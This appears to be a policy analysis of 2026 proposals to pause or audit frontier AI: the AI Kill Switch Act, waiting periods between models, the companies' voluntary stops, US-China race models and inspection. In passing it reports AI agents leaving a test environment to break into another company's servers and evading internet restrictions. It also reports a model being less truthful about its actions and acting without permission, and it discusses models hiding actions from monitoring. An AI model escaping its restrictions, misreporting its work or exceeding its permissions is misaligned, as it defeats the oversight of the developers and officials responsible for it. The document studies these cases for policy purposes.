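- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own parameters.

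The agents' message board at OpenAI was active for less than a week in July, so a company could meet the fifteen-day deadline well after a similar attack had ended.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a proportionate response after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could limit access or computing power before resorting to a shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. It would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance through an audit, operating data or an on-site inspection. The actions listed in the bill restrict a model's use and do not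 mention training, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could stop a company from training a more dangerous successor.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill specifies no other way for an order to end, such as an expiry date or a test for a repaired model to pass, so a company might fix the fault and still have to wait for permission. Congress could reduce the scope for abuse by making orders lapse after, say, 30 days unless the department renewed them with written reasons.

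Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to disobey an emergency order for long. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 15% of its revenue, and the company might find paying it cheaper than switching off its best model. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore.

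The bill also has a large gap, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The exception makes sense for misbehaviour inside a sealed test, since companies might otherwise avoid difficult tests. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the bill, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done.

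A lawyer could argue that the bill does cover the break-in. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company makes available to others. Congress could settle this by covering any serious harm outside the test environment, even if it began during a test.

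The exception also limits what an auditor's finding can lead to. If an auditor showed in a test that a model can hide its actions from monitoring, the Secretary could not issue an order, because no covered incident would have occurred. If an embedded evaluator found the same behaviour in the logs of a model that customers were using, the company would have to report it within 15 days of learning about it, and the Secretary could then issue an order. The bill therefore gives more force to evidence from ordinary use than to evidence from tests, although testing is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

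Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might meet the official minimum and then stop competing on safety. The 15-day deadline supports his doubt that the government could act quickly. But a working off switch would be useful even without a government order, because the company's own staff could use it.

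The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### A waiting period between models

Amodei's proposed speed limit on developing new models would not depend on a bad finding. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from speeding up out of control. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it influenced the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in June that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

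With a wait of *W* days, the cycle in which each model helps build its successor can happen at most 365/*W* times a year. That is about 26 times with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The limit matters most when AI research is fastest. If a new model could build its successor in two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the time to 28 days, and a 90-day wait would stretch it to 104. If the same work took six months, a 14-day wait would make little difference. Older models could continue the research during the wait, so the actual delay might be shorter.

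A standing wait could also make it easier to act on an auditor's finding. If an evaluator found a serious problem during the 90 days, the agency could extend the wait while customers kept using the developer's existing models. Officials might be more willing to do this than to order an emergency shutdown, because it would be much less disruptive.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own new frontier models, and Amodei says it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between this work and capabilities research. The line could be hard to draw, since a model that gets better at finding security holes may also get better at programming in general. METR's embedded team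 might be able to check how Anthropic applies the rule if the team's access covers the relevant logs.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who would control it. This objection is a good reason to limit the agency's power to extend the wait, for example by requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing appeals. It is a weaker argument against a fixed wait, which leaves officials little discretion.

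### The stops of 2026

The Commerce Department, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped or delayed something in 2026, and the companies' own stops were voluntary.

| Stop | Stated cause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order to Anthropic, June | National security | Access to its two newest models | Weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible cyber abilities | Some training, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
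| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Training of its most capable models | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, September | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November | Security and alignment work | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Need for better detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended |

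On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department cited national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as undefined. Anthropic suspended access to the models, perhaps because a company cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign. Informal negotiations ended both this order and the reported pressure on OpenAI to limit its next release, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone fixed the supposed danger or officials simply changed their minds. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

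On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test its defences by attacking them, and expand its monitoring. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks in OpenAI's safety policy. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, is more accurate than calling it a halt.

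In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The following week it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was a separate case. In internal tests, Astra was less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later releases.

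Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

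There is no public evidence that an outside auditor triggered any of these stops. The early warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which reported the July break-in about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. METR and Redwood researchers published their investigation eight days after OpenAI announced its pause. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

The timing also makes METR an unlikely cause of Anthropic's training delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share-sale prospectus on 26 October, before METR published relevant findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An auditor could still have warned either company privately, since evaluators often share findings with developers before publishing them.

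### When domestic rivals continue

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June it suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, but said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

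Other American developers kept developing models in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead and its rivals keep up their pace, it loses half its lead in a six-week stop and all of it in a three-month stop. The longest delay Amodei has described is that of Anthropic's Mythos model. He says the company held it back from February to June, when it was several months ahead, and probably gave up a significant part of that lead.

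The other cases are weaker evidence that competition keeps stops short. OpenAI may have ended its two-week pause because it had made the necessary repairs. The companies also chose stops that left their existing products on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the August pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei described the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. These cases show that a leading company can withstand stopping part of its work for a few weeks, but not whether it could withdraw its best model for months while Google kept selling one.

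Companies might stop for longer if their rivals stopped too. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but reaching agreement with competitors could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic hold back new top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later. By then Google had started releasing Gemini 4, so even a company willing to hold back in return might have decided it could not wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared safety standards body by early 2027, where they could agree on terms.

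A law that bound every American developer would remove much of the domestic pressure, but not the pressure from China. Until there is such a law, a company that stops has to convince its rivals that it has stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the run begin. It believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the dates come only from the company. An embedded evaluator could check them by comparing the original training schedule with chip-use records.

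## Whether a pause can hold while China keeps developing

An embedded evaluator could check whether Anthropic started its training run late, but no American evaluator can see what a Chinese developer is training. This difference is the basis of opponents' main argument against an emergency pause. An American order binds only developers under American law, so Chinese developers keep working and the American lead shrinks for as long as the order lasts. Officials must then either end the pause before anyone has fixed the danger or let China move ahead. If developers expect officials to end the pause early, they also have less reason to fear an auditor's bad finding.

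The argument applies even to people who don't want a general pause. Dario Amodei calls a general pause infeasible, but his November proposals would let the authorities stop a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Chinese developers would not have to obey such an order either.

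### When each country would stop

Suppose the United States and China each have to choose between pausing and continuing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives two versions of this game. The scores are invented, and each country prefers a higher score for itself.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma (US, China) | Assurance game (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
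| Only the US pauses | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Only China pauses | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by continuing AI development, no matter what the other does. If China pauses, the US scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If China continues, the US scores 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so both continue and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paused.

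In the assurance game, each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or continuing. With these scores, a country should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause, so good information about the other side could be enough to stop the race.

Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a joint pause removes the danger, and a government values winning the race at 100, a joint pause at 80 and a catastrophe at zero. If it continues while the other side pauses, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, continuing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the government should join the pause if it puts *p* above 20%. A president who puts it at 30% would stop if the other side did, but one who thinks the danger is a hoax would keep going and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

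In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, but they reject it as a description of the real situation. They argue that racing increases several risks, that winning may bring less than supporters of racing expect, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. The last point undermines the prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that neither country's choice affects the other's. In practice, each government watches the other and responds over years.

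If an auditor shows that a particular American model is likely to escape its developer's control, the US gains nothing by finishing the race with it. Stopping work on it would make sense even if China continued, because that model would be the source of the catastrophe. The objection that China would keep developing is stronger when a finding concerns a general danger that Chinese developers would create anyway.

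Governments may not reason as coolly as the table assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but also a private risk that could grow to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Players' unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. Laboratory players are very different from governments, and each risked only their own payoff, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both countries. But the result suggests that the country behind would be harder to persuade to stop than the country in front.

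### What a lead does for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful a leading team can be and still win the race to build AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster worth zero to everyone.

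The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At zero they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader can be more careful because the team behind has less to gain from cutting corners to overtake it.

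Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall danger by averaging over all possible leads. If capability can vary as much as safety can, their formula gives two fully hostile teams a 67% chance of disaster. The chance is 42% if the two teams are half as hostile, and 83% if there are five fully hostile teams.

These percentages come from a model with a single winner and a single moment of danger, in which the teams cannot negotiate or inspect each other, so they are not forecasts. But the model does make the objection more precise. A country will be more tempted to carry on, rather than stop for safety, when its lead is short and it hates its rival. The model also suggests that policies to lengthen the lead can defeat themselves if they make the rival more hostile. If a policy doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety would stay the same.

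### How far ahead the United States is

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That range is the usual maximum, so the lead could be shorter at a given moment. As the head of a developer, he can compare Chinese models with unreleased American ones, but outsiders cannot check his method.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, says Chinese models lag "by several months or more" on a wide range of public tests, including mathematics, coding and long tasks that agents carry out by themselves. The four-month gap that Mozilla reports between closed American models and open-weight ones is a rougher guide to China's lag, because some open-weight models are not Chinese.

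President Trump has given the longest estimate, a lead of a year to a year and a half, and has said that some people put it at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He did not say how he measured it. His estimate seems at odds with his fear of a slowdown, since a country 18 months ahead can pause for longer before losing its lead than one four months ahead.

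Comparisons of public models leave out models that companies have not released. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model, public tests would have understated the American lead. Chinese developers may hold models back too. A model may also do well on familiar tests because its developer trained it on a better model's answers, and then do worse on new problems.

### How quickly a pause uses up the lead

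A simple model shows what these estimates mean for a pause:

lead after the pause = lead before − (rival's relative speed × length of the pause)

A relative speed of 1 means Chinese developers make as much progress in a month as the American leader normally would. At 0.5 they make half as much. The table shows the remaining American lead in months for starting leads of 4 months, close to Mozilla's figure, and 12 months, the top of Amodei's range. A negative number means China is ahead.

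| Lead before | Relative speed | After a 1.5-month pause | After a 3-month pause | After a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −8 |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 12 months | 1 | 10.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 11.25 | 10.5 | 6 |

The US keeps its lead in every case if the pause lasts three months or less. If the pause lasts a year, the US keeps its lead only if that lead is long to begin with and China moves at half speed. The objection is therefore weak against a pause of the length Anthropic announced in November, but strong against an indefinite pause.

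Slowing down would give up less of the American lead than stopping. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while China continued at full speed, they would lose six months of lead instead of twelve. Even a company that has stopped its main training run may lose less than the table shows. Amodei says smaller-scale work is continuing at Anthropic and will make up some, but far from all, of the six-week delay, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

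The relative speed of 0.5 may be optimistic. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite American restrictions. If so, the relative speed is already slightly above 1 before any pause begins. It could rise further if AI systems sped up AI research in China while American systems stood idle. At a relative speed of 2, a three-month pause would turn a four-month American lead into a two-month deficit.

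The model also treats the US as one developer. An order against a single company would reduce the US lead much less, because the company's American rivals would keep going. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of China and three months ahead of the next American company. If the leader stops, the US is still three months ahead, and a longer stop does not reduce that lead further as long as the second company keeps pace with China. The calculation in the table applies when all frontier models share the danger and the government has to stop every developer at once.

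### Why China might slow down too

Chinese developers may depend partly on American progress, since one way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

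If distillation matters as much as the American agencies think, the effect of a pause depends on whether developers stop releasing new models or stop training them. If a developer withholds a new model but continues its research, Chinese companies have nothing new to copy, and the developer's private lead may even grow. If it stops training but keeps selling its best model, Chinese companies can keep learning from that model until they match it, and would probably slow down only as they got close.

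Chinese developers also face limits on chips and money. Brookings says start-ups in particular lack computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. An American pause would not directly change either limit.

China would probably keep developing at its own pace during an American pause. Its leading developers do their own research, and some have published models that rival American ones at a much lower price. Its government might also spend more on AI if it saw the pause as a chance to catch up. Distillation probably explains some of China's progress, but nobody has shown how much, so it would be risky to rely on China running out of models to copy.

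### Trump's argument and Beijing's answer

Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. Later that month, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the US would not be "putting on brakes". He has also called fears of extinction from AI a hoax. His conclusion follows if there is little danger to weigh against the benefits of winning, but auditors are supposed to help establish how large the danger is.

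Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also responded on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of plans to contain China. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei called for co-operation with China but also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and asked for tighter chip controls.

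Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of closing the gap. Some analysts already see US chip controls as a slowdown forced on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

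Beijing is still concerned about AI's risks. In a June speech, Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber attacks and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

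The same mixture appeared at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, where senior Chinese experts responded to the latest essays by Amodei and Sam Altman. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back the whole field over any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal, which cited the South China Morning Post.

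Gong Ke, who heads an institute for China's AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that a leading developer might not realise in advance that its new model would exceed a safety limit. He also thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

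These three men advise and study government but do not speak for it, though their remarks suggest which agreements are realistic. A proposal to slow all AI development would probably fail in Beijing, as it has so far in Washington. A shared rule against deploying a model that rewrites its own goals might have a better chance, because Gao would restrict such systems anyway. The rule would also need someone who could tell whether a model had rewritten its goals.

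### The US–China dialogue

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel but said of the name only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

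By early December it was unclear whether either was working. According to The Free Press Journal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently held no further AI talks with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under President Biden, so talks do not automatically lead to limits.

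Even a working channel would provide only part of what a joint pause needs. It could help one government warn the other that an AI agent had escaped, or explain that a cyber attack was not deliberate. Gong wants the two countries to agree first on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. But each government would still decide what to tell the other, and incident reports would not cover training runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

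### Chip controls and protection against theft

Amodei's answer to the objection is to slow China by other means. He wants Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In May Anthropic argued that tighter controls on computing power, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Otherwise, it said, China could compete close to the frontier by then. Anthropic would benefit commercially from less distillation, though that doesn't make its forecast wrong.

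In the lead model, chip controls reduce China's relative speed. If they cut it from 1 to 0.5, a four-month lead lasts through an eight-month pause instead of a four-month one. They can also lengthen the lead, since the leader then gains half a month on China in every month of normal work.

The controls have several weaknesses. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies can rent the best American chips remotely in data centres there. The US has so far held back from harsher measures against smuggling or against companies that distil American models. Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

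Chip controls also work slowly. A developer that already has its chips can keep using them, so a new export rule would do little to support an order to stop American training next week. Controls can provide time for a later pause, but only if Congress and the White House enforce them well before it starts. They may also make a joint pause harder, because Beijing sees them as proof that the US wants to hold China back. *Racing to the Precipice* describes both effects, with a longer lead making the leader safer and greater enmity making it less safe.

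Protection against theft has fewer drawbacks. Even without a pause, a Chinese developer could erase most of the American lead at once by stealing a model's parameters. Anthropic said one reason for delaying its next model was to better protect its parameters. A six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead. If theft would eliminate the whole lead, the delay is worthwhile if the extra security reduces the chance of theft by about 25 percentage points. For a company that is a year ahead, about 12 points would be enough. Nobody knows the real chance of theft, but pausing to improve security can help protect a lead even though it uses up some of it.

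### A short pause within the lead

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei briefly argues that a country in the lead can use part of that lead for safety and still be ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei could take the argument further. He considers the American lead larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier forward after catching up. That would be harder than catching up, because the leading country has nobody to copy.

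But nobody can promise to fix a fault in three months. A gap in internet restrictions may take only a few weeks to close. If the model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, researchers may not know how to fix it, and the lead could run out while they look for a solution. Officials would then face the choice that the objection predicts.

The effects of repeated pauses also add up. If China moves as fast as the US normally does, four six-week pauses shorten the American lead by 24 weeks, and American developers never recover that time. If China moves at half that speed, a three-month pause shortens the lead by a month and a half, which American developers recover after three months of normal work. A government might therefore treat the lead as limited and pause only for faults that a pause is likely to fix. It would need an auditor's help to judge which faults those are.

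### A pause that depends on China

The US could also promise to pause only if China does. If each country could check the other and restart as soon as it found a violation, neither could gain much by pretending to pause. Each would then be choosing, roughly, between both pausing and both continuing. A conditional offer could therefore work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government would most like to continue alone but still prefers both pausing to both continuing.

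Amodei has not said whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether such a pause would be desirable, a question the writer Scott Alexander has also raised. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition is about China, since he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

China might have less reason than the US to accept a joint pause, because it would keep American developers ahead. Beijing might ask for an end to the chip controls in return. American hawks would probably refuse, because China could then resume development with more chips than before. Slowing both sides down would raise the same problem in a milder form.

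Countries other than the US and China might also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, so an agreement between the US and China would cover most of the immediate danger, but it would cover less as computing became cheaper.

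### Inspecting each other

A conditional pause depends on how quickly inspectors can detect violations. If they take *d* months to discover that a country has secretly resumed training, that country gains up to *d* months of full-speed development. An American government with a 12-month lead might tolerate a three-month delay in catching a Chinese violation, but one with a four-month lead would have little margin left. China would worry about a secret American training run, which would put it even further behind.

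Fist and colleagues want the US to use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them, and want countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means together. They cite a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international co-ordination. These recommendations cover only preparation, and no inspection regime exists.

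Inspectors would probably start with the hardware, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from customers' ordinary use of the same chips. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, catching fairly small hidden runs requires the highest level of assurance, and nobody had come close to reaching that level even with a willing American company.

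Each country would also have to let its rival's inspectors, or neutral ones, near its most valuable secrets. American developers already withhold model architecture from American evaluators, so they seem unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. Inspectors could instead look only at chip counts, power use and a summary of each computing job. This would expose fewer secrets, but inspectors would miss more, including progress from better methods on the same hardware.

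A race encourages secrecy, which makes all of this harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from running ahead of safety knowledge. It adds that commercial rivals are much less inclined to hold back than scientific ones. Checks on a mutual pause in the near future would therefore be weak, and the pause would make most sense for the US if it were short enough that the US would keep its lead even if China cheated.

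### Audits without the power to stop

Most of the objection does not apply if the auditor can only report. In the lead model, the length of the pause is then the time the audit holds up training. That time is close to zero for an embedded evaluator, who reads documents and runs tests while training continues. A month of testing before release delays revenue and customers' access, but the developer can spend that month working on its next model.

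An audit slows development when training has to wait for it. If American companies each trained three frontier models a year and had to wait a month for an auditor to approve the start of each, they would lose three months of progress a year. If Chinese developers progressed as fast as American ones do when they aren't waiting, a 4-month American lead would last 16 months. This is a strong reason to let auditors work alongside the developer and to require permission in advance only for the most dangerous steps.

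Auditors could also reduce the US lead over China if they leaked secrets. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems is another target for Chinese spies, and the theft of a model's parameters could reduce the lead far more than any delay. Hawks have a legitimate reason to insist on security checks, restricted computers and small teams, even if these make it harder to recruit auditors.

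What an auditor publishes might also affect the race. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that the danger usually rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that the effect depends on the gap between teams, which may compete less if they learn it is wide but cut corners to win if they learn it is narrow. A report that an American developer was only weeks ahead of a Chinese rival could therefore make both countries less careful. An auditor could limit this risk by publishing its conclusions about safeguards but not precise measurements of unreleased models, although readers would then have less evidence to check those conclusions against.

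An audit report with no legal force can still lead to a pause, because the developer may choose to act on it or officials may press the company to stop. A pause would reduce the US lead over China, but the audit would give the developer and officials better information about the danger, which they could weigh against the lead lost in a pause of a given length. Without the audit, the US would know roughly how far ahead of China it was but much less about whether its own models were safe to use.

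## Why accelerationists and national-security hawks divide

Accelerationists and national-security hawks can object to the same audit bill for opposite reasons, even though audits would give the government more information about American models, which ought to appeal to both. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private auditors. An accelerationist may think this gives officials too much influence over developers. Josh Gottheimer, the House Democrat who wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models, says third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X.

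The argument is also confusing because it covers at least five questions:

- Should developers let in outside auditors voluntarily?
- Should the law require audits by licensed private auditors?
- Should a government agency test models itself?
- Should officials have the power to stop a model?
- Should the United States restrict sales of advanced chips to China?

A person's answer to one question is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for example, fits neither label well. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that in June his office issued the order that led Anthropic to take two models offline. But he also saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*.

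### Why some accelerationists reject any mandate

According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread unemployment were legitimate concerns, but that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. By September 2026 he was telling CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

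He objects mainly to what a regulator would do with its power, and he fears censorship as well as delay. After the midterms he predicted that Democrats would set up a federal department of AI, which would hold back a model until its developer addressed officials' concerns. He expected those concerns to include "disinformation and misinformation", as they did when officials pressed social media companies during the COVID pandemic, Freedom Bunker reports.

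Some Democrats want a strong regulator. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. His summary of the plan includes no power over political content, but an official who can block a release could use that power to pressure a laboratory over such content. The censorship objection is much weaker against a private auditor who checks for specified dangers and can't block anything.

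Sacks would rely on product liability instead, so that people harmed by a model could sue its developer. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen this approach, with strict liability rules starting on 9 December. But the European Union also regulates AI developers directly, so a government can use both approaches.

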